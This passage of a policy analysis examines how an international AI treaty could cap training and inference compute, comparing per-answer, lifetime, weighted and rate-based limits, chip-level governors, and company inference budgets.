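For this reason the draft also restricts research. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover improvements in inference algorithms as well as in pre-training and post-training. The article itself is less clear, because its list of restricted research covers training methods, new approaches to AI and better chips but doesn't mention inference. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A treaty that relies on a safety margin should include inference methods in its list of restricted research.

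That part of the ban would be the hardest to enforce. Research on training large models needs many chips, and the draft estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total. Research on prompts, checkers and agent software needs little more than access to a model. The number of people who could do it is closer to the draft's estimate of how many have basic technical knowledge of AI, which runs from several million to tens of millions. Many of them would be doing it as part of an ordinary software job.

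Scher and colleagues seem to expect that the cap won't prevent all of this. They note that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at a critical task, and they want the agreement's technical body to track such methods and test models regularly. The body could then propose a lower cap. In an emergency, its director could also lower the cap immediately for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But a lower cap would come too late for models that developers had already trained and released under the old one.

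### How far the cap can fall

A low cap also forbids training that poses little danger. The draft has exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, allowing training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It has no such exemption for a new general-purpose model, even one that would be weaker than models anyone can already download.

The burden grows quickly if the cap must be lowered below MIRI's figure to allow for inference. To hold performance to the level of a 10^24 FLOP training run when 100 times the inference is useful, the cap would have to be between 1.9 × 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of that size costs $20,000 to $40,000, which a university group or a small company could afford.

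Developers could also break the lower cap on hardware that nobody would be monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take two years to break the 10^24 cap, but only two to four weeks to break the lower one. One reader of the MIRI post objected on the forum LessWrong that a cap should depend on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for a superintelligence, the reader pointed out, a single H100 could do the training in 27 hours, and no inspectorate could prevent that.

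Enforcement therefore limits the size of the margin. If the drafter wants a forbidden run to take at least a year on the largest unmonitored cluster, the cap can't go below about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. With a danger line of 10^25 FLOP, that allows a margin of a factor of 20, enough to absorb between 32 and 66 times the ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues mention that the agreement might have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster to eight H100s. That would double the margin to 40, but inspectors would have to find many more small clusters, and according to the draft, even clusters of 16 H100s are likely to be hard to find.

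## Counting training and inference in one total

A lower training cap works only if the drafter guesses correctly how much extra inference will help. Another approach is to cap the sum of training and inference compute, so that compute counts the same at either stage.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has made the most detailed proposal for counting training and inference compute together. His 2023 essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for a hard limit on the compute used to train any one neural network and a bound on how fast it runs. A 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, goes further by proposing, in its eighth chapter, a limit on the compute behind everything a model produces. Its appendixes explain how to count that compute.

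### What goes into the sum

The count starts from one output, such as an answer, and includes every earlier computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Aguirre calls this set the compute causal graph. It includes the inference that wrote the answer, the training of the model and the preparation of the training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the compute behind that text also counts, and so on backwards. The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

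Three quantities follow from the graph:

- Training Compute is all the compute in the causal graph of a neural network.
- Output Compute is all the compute in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the Output Compute added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Aguirre uses it for a separate limit on speed.

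Aguirre gives rules for common cases. With the running example's numbers, they work out as follows:

| Model | What counts | Training Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example model, trained on text that people wrote | Its own training run | 10^25 FLOP |
| The same model after fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP | Both runs, plus any preparation of the new data | at least 1.01 × 10^25 |
| A new model trained on a trillion tokens, which software picked from ten trillion that the example model wrote | The example model's training (10^25), the writing (2 × 10^24) and the new training (6 × 10^23) | 1.26 × 10^25 |
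| The best of ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each, chosen by people | Only the chosen model's run | 10^24 |

European regulators already count some compute used outside a model's own training run. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a small model distilled from a larger one counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did, because the larger model's compute counts too.

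The last row of the table is more lenient. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that leaving out discarded work lets developers game the count, so they would count all ten runs, or 10^25 FLOP. Their rule is safer for a cap, because a developer could otherwise make many attempts at a model and declare only the successful one.

Aguirre's documents differ on what the limit covers. Chapter 8 sets it at 10^27 FLOP for "the total compute going into any AI model output". Appendix B applies the same 10^27 to training runs and gives inference only a speed limit, and Appendix D also treats the two as separate. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but only Chapter 8's version limits the total compute of a system that runs for months. The 10^27 figure was larger than any training run when Aguirre proposed it, and it is still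 about ten times the compute of recent frontier models.

### How far back the count goes

Aguirre's definition, read literally, also includes the code that a model writes for its developer's engineers, because different code could have produced a different model. If agents running on the example model write some of the software for its successor, the successor's count starts at 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25, the developer couldn't train the successor unless people had changed the code significantly.

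Each computation counts once, however many later steps depend on it, so the total grows by one training run per generation. If every model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and helps build the next, the tenth generation would reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, even though each run used only a tenth of that. This accumulation is the accounting's most attractive feature for a drafter who worries most about models building better models.

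However, the same rule counts compute that no developer could trace. Much recent text on the web comes from AI models. If a model trains on an AI-written page that nobody has edited significantly, the compute behind that page counts toward the model's total, including the training of whichever model wrote it. An answer that draws on a web search would have the same problem.

Casper and colleagues avoid this by exempting resources that anyone can get for free. They argue that records of where such data and models came from are often inconsistent, and that everyone can already use them without effort. They suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released within about six months before starting the new model. A workable treaty would probably need a similar exemption, but this would also let a developer train on the output of an open-weight model that took 10^26 FLOP to build,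 and count none of that compute.

A model's count also depends on what makes a human change significant, which Aguirre does not define. Customers' conversations with the example service are a hard case because people write half of every exchange. Generating a year of these conversations takes 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer trained its next model on the logs, that model's count could include all of this compute, which is 73 times the example cap, or almost none of it.

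### Adding the compute of a single answer

The simplest way to apply a single total is to add up the training and inference compute used to produce each output, as Chapter 8 proposes. Suppose the example model writes 100 million tokens to solve one problem, 10,000 times as many as in an ordinary answer. That takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which adds 0.0002% to a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

Tasks of this size already exist. *The AI Theorist reveals excitonic structure in α-RuCl3* (2026) describes a study of a magnetic material in which AI models did much of the work and used 154 million tokens. The models wrote less than 1% of these tokens and read the rest. If the example model had processed all of them, the total would have risen by 0.0003%.

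For inference to match the training run, the example model would have to write 50 trillion tokens for a single answer.

Simply adding training and inference compute rewards developers for replacing training with inference, which the combined total is meant to prevent. Based on the token counts in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, a developer that trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 can produce equally good answers by using about 14 times as many tokens. This adds less than 3 × 10^16 FLOP of inference per answer but cuts training by 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total falls by 90%.

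The rule would still need a small adjustment to be usable, because a developer that trained at exactly the cap would exceed it by generating a single token. Developers would have to train slightly below the cap, and leaving 1% of it free would allow 500 billion tokens per output.

### Systems that work from their own output

Plain addition does restrict a system whose outputs feed into one another, because each output then carries the compute of all the earlier ones. Take a group of agents that runs without interruption at 10^20 FLOP/s, Aguirre's proposed speed limit. Every plan, test result and note goes back into the system as input. The time it takes to reach the limit on Output Compute is

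10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

If the underlying model took 10^26 FLOP to train, that compute is already in the total, and the system reaches the limit after 104 days. This speed would take about 100,000 H100s running at top speed, or a million, roughly 6% of the world's AI chips, running at 10% of top speed.

Much smaller systems would reach the example cap. Suppose the developer leaves 1% of the cap unused and sets 1,000 copies to work on one project, each writing 50 tokens a second and using the others' results. Together they run at 10^16 FLOP/s, so they also use up the remaining 10^23 FLOP in 116 days. If the copies read eight tokens for every one they write, they use it up in 13 days. A project with all the example service's computing power would use it up in 72 minutes.

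The service would never reach the limit this way, although it uses far more compute than the 1,000 copies. Its customers' answers don't depend on one another, so they belong to separate causal graphs. The rule therefore fits one danger fairly well, that of a large group of agents working on a single project for a long time. Under Appendix B's wording, though, the same agents could run at 10^20 FLOP/s for years, because their inference would never count toward the training total.

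The operator can also easily avoid the rule. If a person rewrites the system's instructions and notes every 90 days, and the change qualifies as significant, the count restarts before the system reaches 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule could specify that the notes still count, but inspectors would then have to judge how much of a project's direction came from people and how much from the agents.

### Adding everything a model ever writes

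A drafter could instead count all the inference a model performs over its lifetime, whether or not the answers are connected. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes lifetime compute as a one-time amount for training plus an amount for inference proportional to the number of tokens the model generates.

The example service, with its billion answers a day, matches the training run in five days. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, gives a few weeks for a model with a billion queries a day. The two estimates agree if its typical answer has about 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000. With fewer customers, the same model would take much longer:

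| Answers a day | Inference a day | Days until inference equals training | Training plus one year of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 500 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 million | 2 × 10^23 | 50 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10^24 | 5 | 7.4 × 10^26 |

All three rows describe the same model, and it is equally capable in each. A lifetime total mostly measures how popular a model is.

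If training and inference combined were capped at 10^25 FLOP, a developer that used the full amount for training would have none left to answer users' questions, so it would have to train with less. At an exchange rate of 1.4, Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute puts 58% into training. The remaining 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP would run the service for two or three days. The model would be only slightly weaker, since 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP is more than half the compute of the original training run.

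Raising the cap to make room for customers would weaken its limit on training, most of all for developers with the fewest users. A cap of 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP would let the example service run for a year. But a developer serving only 10 million answers a day could then train with about 68 times as much compute as the example developer, even though a larger model takes more compute to run. A military laboratory with a few hundred users could use nearly the whole amount for training.

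A lifetime total would at least encourage efficiency. Extra training can produce a smaller model of the same quality that takes less compute to run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the break-even number of tokens as the extra training compute divided by the compute saved per token. If another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training cut the compute per token from 2 × 10^11 to 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP, the savings would equal the extra training compute after 4 × 10^13 tokens, or four days of the example service.

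Nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will generate, and the same paper treats lifetime output as a random quantity when it works out the best choice. A developer can plan for an average, but a treaty must determine whether a particular model is legal. Under a combined cap, a training run that looked legal in January could put a model over the cap in June because it had attracted more customers than expected. The developer could then fine-tune the model slightly and call the result a new one, unless the rule counted the old model's inference toward the totals of all its descendants.

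### Weighting inference by what it replaces

Both versions of plain addition treat a FLOP of inference as equal to a FLOP of training, but inference on one answer can replace far more training compute than it uses. The third way of adding therefore uses a conversion like the one Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for legal thresholds. At the rate from Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, a model that uses 14 times the usual number of tokens on an answer counts as having had ten times as much training compute. For the example model, that is about 140,000 tokens, and its training would count as 10^26 FLOP.

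Of the three ways of adding, only this one follows capability at all closely. It gives a model with little training more freedom to reason at length, and it would stop a model at the cap from doing more than ordinary answers. If the usual answer has 10,000 tokens and the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the longest legal answer is

10,000 × (10^25 ÷ training compute)^c

where c is the exchange rate.

| Training compute | Longest answer at a rate of 1.16 | At 1.4 | At 2.0 |
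| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 × 10^24 | 22,000 | 26,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^24 | 145,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 10^23 | 2.1 million | 6.3 million | 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of seven for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and by almost fifty for one trained with 10^23. Negotiators would have to agree on one column, and each side would prefer the one that suited its own models. The evidence would not settle the argument because, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Their rates for mathematics and coding also differ from those for other tasks, so an inspector would need to know what kind of task the model was doing.

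The weight also depends on the answer length that the treaty treats as normal. If that is 500 tokens, an ordinary answer from the example service is 20 times that length, and the model would count as having used 8 to 13 times its actual training compute.

A fixed number of tokens can't be right for every job, because longer jobs take more tokens even when the model isn't reasoning any harder. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post on Redwood Research's blog, separates longer tasks from harder reasoning as causes of rising compute per task. Its graph, drawn with invented data, shows a model that at first needs about twice the compute for a task twice as long, just as a person needs twice the time. Past a certain length, the model's performance levels off and each further gain takes more and more compute. Only the compute beyond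 the straight part of the curve substitutes for training.

A weighted total that ignored this would treat a request for fourteen routine reports as a tenfold increase in training, and a customer could avoid that by asking for the reports one at a time. The drafter could base the usual amount on the length of the job, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses anywhere from 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work. That tenfold range changes the training-equivalent total by a factor of five to seven.

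### Closing the gap without new loopholes

The argument for a single total is that any line between training and inference gives developers an incentive to move work across it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which the developer partly distilled V3. Data generation, distillation and reinforcement learning already mix the two stages.

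Newer methods make training and inference harder to tell apart. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a search in which a small model used 1.87 billion tokens to produce programs that other models then follow. The search is inference, but its benefits last, like those of training. If both counted toward one total, an inspector would not have to classify the search, a developer would gain nothing by relabeling it as one or the other, and the treaty would need no new clause for the next such method.

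This is an advantage over a rule that counts only training, and it holds best for work done before a model's release. After release, each way of adding inference to training loses part of that advantage. Plain addition per answer removes the reason to rename work but leaves the substitution gap open, as in the case of the developer that cut its total by 90%. A lifetime total closes the gap only for developers with many customers. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a billion equally good answers a day from a model with a tenth of the training would take up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, five times the cap. A group with one question could get an answer of the same length from the same model and add almost nothing to the total.

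The weighted total closes the gap to the extent that the exchange rate is right, but it gives developers a new and very strong reason to classify as much long reasoning as possible as data preparation. In the example, 130,000 extra tokens take 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP and count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training, so each extra FLOP counts about 3.5 billion times. If the developer did the same reasoning in advance, as data preparation, and trained the model on the results, each FLOP would count once.

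Forethought objects in its essay that a combined threshold depends on how people use a model, and this objection applies most strongly here. Two customers could run identical copies of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and only the one who asked for the longer answer would break the rule. Ord's suggestion to test models at a large inference budget avoids this problem because each model gets one result, whoever uses it.

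A company that hosts its own model could obey a weighted total only by stopping answers at the length in the table. In practice, the rule would be a per-answer limit that tightens as training compute rises. The user of a downloaded model could let its answers run past the limit.

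## Limiting the compute behind one answer or one running system

A drafter can also limit inference directly, with a per-answer limit or a rate limit alongside the training cap. Under the best-known proposed rate limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, one system could take 20 seconds to finish an answer that uses a million times the ordinary compute. A per-answer limit would rule out that answer, but it would let an operator run millions of copies that each write short answers.

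### What 10^20 FLOP/s allows

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes this figure as a hard limit that governments could adjust later. Operators would have to report any model that runs faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, at first with good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually with a verified figure attached to each output. A developer that used no more than a tenth of both the hard limit and the training cap could avoid strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless.

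Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s. The example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at the limit it could produce 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, enough for ten million copies each writing 50 tokens a second.

| | Reporting line, 10^18 FLOP/s | Highest rate that could avoid strict liability, 10^19 | Hard limit, 10^20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
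| H100s at top speed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens a second | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| Ordinary copies | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Copies needing 100 times the compute | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies needing 10,000 times the compute | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that the chips always run at top speed. At 10% of top speed, 100,000 H100s run only a million ordinary copies, and ten million copies take a million chips. The treaty therefore has to say whether it limits the chips' rated speed or the operations they perform, because at 10% of top speed the two differ tenfold. Rated speed is easier to check, since an inspector only has to count chips.

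The treaty also has to specify the number format of the operations it counts. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with 1,000 H100s and also with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which implies that a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100. On 16-bit numbers it is only two to three times as fast, so the tenfold ratio probably comes from rating the B200 on shorter numbers. Unless the treaty fixes the format, the two sides could interpret the same text as setting limits that differ by a factor of about four.

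Either way, the limit is high. The whole example service runs at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use 10^25 FLOP a day on inference in late 2025, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. By that estimate, one system could legally use nearly as much compute as OpenAI had for all its customers.

### Ten million workers or one fast mind

By Epoch AI's rough conversion of copies into workers, ten million copies of a model would do the work of 5 to 50 million people on tasks the model can do. Holding a group of agents to the output of 10,000 people, roughly as many as the frontier labs employed combined, would require a limit between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 500 to 5,000 times lower than Aguirre's limit and well below the level at which anyone would have to report.

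The limit could still bind if the first superhuman systems need enormous amounts of compute. If each copy needs 10,000 times the ordinary amount, the limit allows only 1,000 copies. This applies Ord's argument about costly inference to a single system. But if the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, the 10,000-fold difference would disappear in four to six years, and the limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep binding.

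Aguirre accepts part of this, describing compute limits as a blunt tool that, unless set quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Aguirre wants the limits to stop a runaway to superintelligence and leaves the rest to liability and safety regulation. That division is reasonable, but a drafter worried about large numbers of human-level AI researchers shouldn't expect a 10^20 limit to help much.

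The limit also doesn't slow down a single copy. AI 2027 projected chips fast enough to run copies at 1,350 tokens a second. With the example model, one such copy uses 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 1/370,000 of the limit. It could write the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used to do an hour of human work in 1 to 12 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, the same work takes half an hour to five and a half hours.

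Stopping AI from thinking much faster than people would require a separate cap on tokens per second per copy. Operators might not mind this very much, because AI 2027 projects that the same chips produce about 15 times as many tokens in total when they run many slow copies instead of a few fast ones. The cap would push operators towards larger groups of slower copies, which would hinder work in which each step depends on the last but hardly affect work that can easily be split among copies.

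### Building the limit into the chips

Aguirre would enforce the limit through security features in the chips. Each chip would obey signed instructions from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. Several governors could share control, so that a chip needed signatures from some minimum number of them, which would suit a treaty between rivals. *Keep the Future Human* describes three ways to use this control:

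- Under a metered licence, the chip may perform a set amount of work, counted in time, FLOP or tokens, and then stops until the governor renews its permission.
- A speed limit prevents a model from running faster than the governor allows.
- A list of permitted connections means that a chip can network only with chips named on it, which caps the size of a cluster.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes much the same mechanisms for stopping large training runs, including tamper-proof FLOP caps and fixed groups of chips. Aguirre thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Al Ramiah and colleagues are less confident about timing and warn that mechanisms requiring modified hardware are among the least ready for use.

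Lists of permitted connections work much better for training than for inference. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but agents that work together only have to exchange text. At about four bytes a token, ten million copies of a model write a total of 2 gigabytes a second, which one fast data-centre cable can carry. In Aguirre's scheme, clusters need a governor's regular permission if their high-speed connections link 10^18 FLOP/s. An operator could run 110 clusters of 900 H100s, each below that threshold, and have the agents on them cooperate over an ordinary network.

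A metered licence would catch this if it covered all of an operator's chips rather than one cluster. But it would then limit the company's whole output, even if the copies had nothing to do with each other. Since Aguirre wants governors to receive only usage data, with no access to models or text, a governor couldn't tell whether the operator had used 10^20 FLOP on one answer or on 50,000.

### What counts as one answer

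Suppose the treaty allows 100,000 tokens per answer, ten times the ordinary amount. An agent writing 50 tokens a second reaches that limit in 33 minutes. If the count resets with every request to the model, the agent can carry on for days, because one task may take hundreds of requests. Counting tokens across the whole task instead would make many ordinary long jobs illegal.

An Anthropic project from September 2026 shows how much turns on this. As Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes it, the company gave its Mythos 5 model one brief, to find new systems built around a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, and filed 19 reports for people to review. If the example model had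 processed the same number of tokens, the compute per answer would have been:

| What counts as the answer | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of an ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session, on average | 227,000 | 4.5 × 10^16 | 23 |
| One report, on average | 11.3 million | 2.3 × 10^18 | 1,100 |
| The whole search | 215.6 million | 4.3 × 10^19 | 22,000 |

The averages also don't show how much compute went into a particular result. The enzyme system that Anthropic announced came from a side path, in which one agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading raw DNA, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and checked the literature. Counting only the work that led to that report would give a much smaller number than including the failed leads. But an operator who runs hundreds of agents and keeps the one good find is doing a form of repeated sampling, so the failures should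 count.

One workable definition of one answer's compute is all the compute used between one human instruction and the next, which makes the search a single answer. But an operator could restart the count by adding instructions. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model checks in with the user sooner at lower effort settings. A developer could have its agents check in every half hour, and a user who typed "continue" each time would restart the count. To prevent this, the rule would have to say that human input restarts the count only if it changes the work, and inspectors would have to judge whether what people typed did so.

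Counting each session as a separate answer would also leave a gap, because an agent can write notes that let the next session continue the same job. A limit on all the compute an operator uses for one project over a fixed period, such as 30 days, would be harder to get around, although the operator would still have some say over where one project ends and another begins.

The drafter must also decide whether to count the compute that tools use. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude models designed small proteins that attach to a target, using other programs to design and fold the candidates. In one mode, Anthropic gave the models up to 12,500 H100-hours over 48 hours. With the chips at top speed, that is 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the enzyme search, and probably little of it went on the language models' own tokens.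 If tools don't count, an agent can call a second language model as a "tool" to do its reasoning. If all tools count, the limit also covers protein folding, weather simulation and software testing. Counting every general-purpose language model that an agent calls, but not specialised software, would close that loophole.

### When cooperating agents are one system

A rate limit has the same problem when applied to systems. Nearly any definition would treat the enzyme search as a single system, since the agents shared a brief, one agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the scientists gave only high-level direction. But with the example model, the search would have averaged 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about what six H100s deliver at 10% of their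 top speed. Anthropic could have run 180,000 such searches at once without reaching Aguirre's limit, and 1,800 without reaching the reporting line.

So the definition of a system matters only for groups thousands of times larger than this project, and those are also likely to be more loosely organised. A drafter could define a system by who runs it, which agents use each other's results, or which chips it shares.

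Defining a system by common ownership is simple to state, but it would count everything a large company does as one system. A company could also get around the limit by splitting a project among subsidiaries or contractors.

Grouping computations by whether they exchange results best captures what makes a collective dangerous. Aguirre takes this approach by counting every earlier computation that could have affected an output. Taken literally, this rule would put two unrelated companies' agents in one system if they edit the same public code, and it might do the same for any agents that read each other's posts on the web.

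Shared hardware is the easiest to inspect, but it gives the strangest results. *Keep the Future Human* suggests approximating a single model's rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. By that measure, the example service is one system running at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, even though its customers are unconnected, while a team of agents spread over two data centres counts as two systems.

A better rule would probably combine the tests, treating agents as one system if the same organisation directs them and they can use each other's results within, say, a day. A company could still run two systems that swapped results once a week, but feedback between them would be much slower, and slowing feedback is a large part of a rate limit's purpose.

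### Quotas and effort settings already in use

AI companies already limit how much each customer can use, mainly to share out capacity and prevent abuse. Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four set such quotas and meter the tokens in every request. They also count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens. A regulator could adjust the quotas to change how much inference people can buy, without new equipment.

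Existing rate limits, however, are far too high to serve as safety limits. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. The enzyme search averaged 167,000 tokens a minute, so a customer on the top tier could process tokens 60 times as fast. Customers can also move up a tier by spending more. OpenAI's tiers start at $5 and the top one requires $1,000 in payments, which wouldn't deter anyone with a serious plan.

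Quotas limit the pace of work but not its total. A request over the limit fails, and the customer can try again shortly afterwards. Anthropic also sets separate limits for batch jobs and for agents that it hosts, so customers can combine the allowances. A treaty would need a single limit covering all these routes. Companies can apply a shared limit when they choose to, since Anthropic's customers draw on the same quota whether their requests are processed in the United States or anywhere in the world.

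Some quotas depend on the model. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reports that in July Anthropic gave its Max and Team Premium subscribers about half the normal usage limits on its new Fable 5 model. Customers on cheaper plans had to buy credits, and received a one-time credit of $100. Anthropic did this because of demand, but a treaty could similarly give a smaller allowance to models trained with more compute, if it removed the option to pay for more.

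Effort settings look more like a per-answer limit, but they don't fix an amount of compute. According to Anthropic's documentation, most Claude models work at high effort by default, and users can lower the setting or raise it to "max". The setting affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes on its own. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, notes that several recent Claude models accept only an effort level, not a fixed number of reasoning tokens, leaving the model to decide how much it needs.

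*LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026), a guide for programmers, describes a second control called a task budget, which covers the total tokens an agent uses over a series of steps. This total is the right unit for a treaty. However, task budgets are currently advisory, so the model uses the budget to pace its work but can exceed it. A legal limit would need the provider's software to stop the agent when it reaches the budget.

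### Declaring a maximum

The proposals closest to a per-answer limit would not set a ceiling. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and support this with signed technical specifications and logs that auditors can check. They would also test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and, in high-risk uses, keep full records of the model's reasoning, which auditors could request.

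A declared maximum would be very useful under a training cap because the safety margin the cap needs depends on how far an operator can raise inference above the ordinary amount. Without a limit, the drafter has to guess. If the provider declares a maximum of ten times the ordinary amount and inspectors enforce it, the margin is a factor of 5 at an exchange rate of 1.4. At 100 times, it would be 27. Any reasonable maximum would still allow small increases, and these can matter. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

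The declaration is weak because it covers only a single call. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a hacking agent whose underlying model scores below the danger line in isolation. Over many calls, the agent maps a target, tries attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities. With a declared maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, 300 calls could use 30 million tokens, or 3,000 times the ordinary amount. If all of those tokens helped as much as the exchange rate implies, which is unlikely, the margin would have to be about 300 instead of 5. The provider should also declare a maximum for the whole task.

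Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest that companies do an extra review before releasing a model with extended reasoning. They also suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do. That would be a sensible way to choose the limit. Testers could raise the token budget until a small group with a few weeks and a modest sum could do something dangerous, and the limit would go below that point.

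### Whether the limit follows the model, the user or the hardware

A limit attached to the model is the easiest to write. The provider's software enforces it for every customer. It can also depend on training compute, so that a model at the cap has a lower limit on answer length than a smaller one. But a user can stay within the limit by sending 1,000 separate requests about one problem and keeping the best answer. In the earlier example of a model that succeeds 1% of the time, 1,000 tries with a perfect checker were almost certain to succeed.

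To catch that, the limit has to apply to each user's combined requests. Users can get around this by opening several accounts or spreading their requests over several companies. Ansari rated twenty controls against twelve combinations of attacker and skill, and found rate limits adequate against two, partly effective against four, and not applicable to the other six. None of the twenty was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself, which is the most important case for a treaty.

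Cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of inference instead. Goemans and colleagues think this might work for misuse that needs a lot of compute, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but they doubt that the bursts would stand out. Their doubt is reasonable, because a thousand ordinary answers come to 10 million tokens, and a customer on Anthropic's highest tier can have the model read that many in a minute. Goemans and colleagues would therefore treat a burst as grounds for inspecting a customer's logs only if an automatic filter had also flagged the content and the customer had no known legitimate reason for the work.

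Hardware limits are the only ones that apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove software limits, but they are also the coarsest. Eight H100s can hold a model with 100 billion parameters, and at 10% of their top speed they would write a thousand 10,000-token answers in about 42 minutes. Their combined rated speed is less than a hundredth of Aguirre's reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover a large share of the world's small companies and university laboratories, and the chips still could not detect whether the thousand answers were to one question or to a thousand different ones.

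## Setting total inference budgets for companies and states

A total budget counts all the inference compute that a company or state uses over a period, so inspectors don't need to decide where one answer ends or which agents belong to one system. They still need to know whose compute it is and, if the treaty limits only some uses, what it was for.

### The terms of a budget

The length of the period matters because a company can save up its allowance. Suppose the example developer may use 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year for its own research, a tenth of what its service uses to serve customers. If it moved the service's chips to research, it could use the whole year's allowance in about 37 days. An allowance of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP a fortnight adds up to the same yearly total but prevents the company from using it all at once.

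Choosing a unit for the budget involves a tradeoff between how easily inspectors can count it and how closely it tracks what the treaty is meant to limit. Chip-hours are easier to count than FLOP, but an operator that raised its chips from 10% to 20% of their top speed would generate twice as many tokens on the same budget. A percentage of the company's own chips is probably the easiest limit to agree on, but the compute it allows grows whenever the company buys more chips.

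The treaty also has to assign each chip's compute to one budget holder. Developers often rent chips from cloud companies, and without a clear rule each side could say the compute counts toward the other's budget. For open-weight models, the budget holder has to be whoever runs the chips.

Trading allowances would leave the total unchanged and let compute go to whoever values it most. That seems harmless for customer use, but trading research allowances could defeat the purpose of the limits, because a developer that bought the allowances of two rivals its own size would have three times its intended limit.

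Exemptions for safety monitoring or medicine are easy to justify, but each one gives developers a reason to relabel other work.

### A cap on research compute

The most detailed proposal for a company budget comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November by two members of the AI Futures Project. They would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company and its auditors would work out that share in four steps:

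1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the GPU-hours and the time window. For inference it also records the model, the account behind the request, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. If one of its agents starts a research job, the log links the two.
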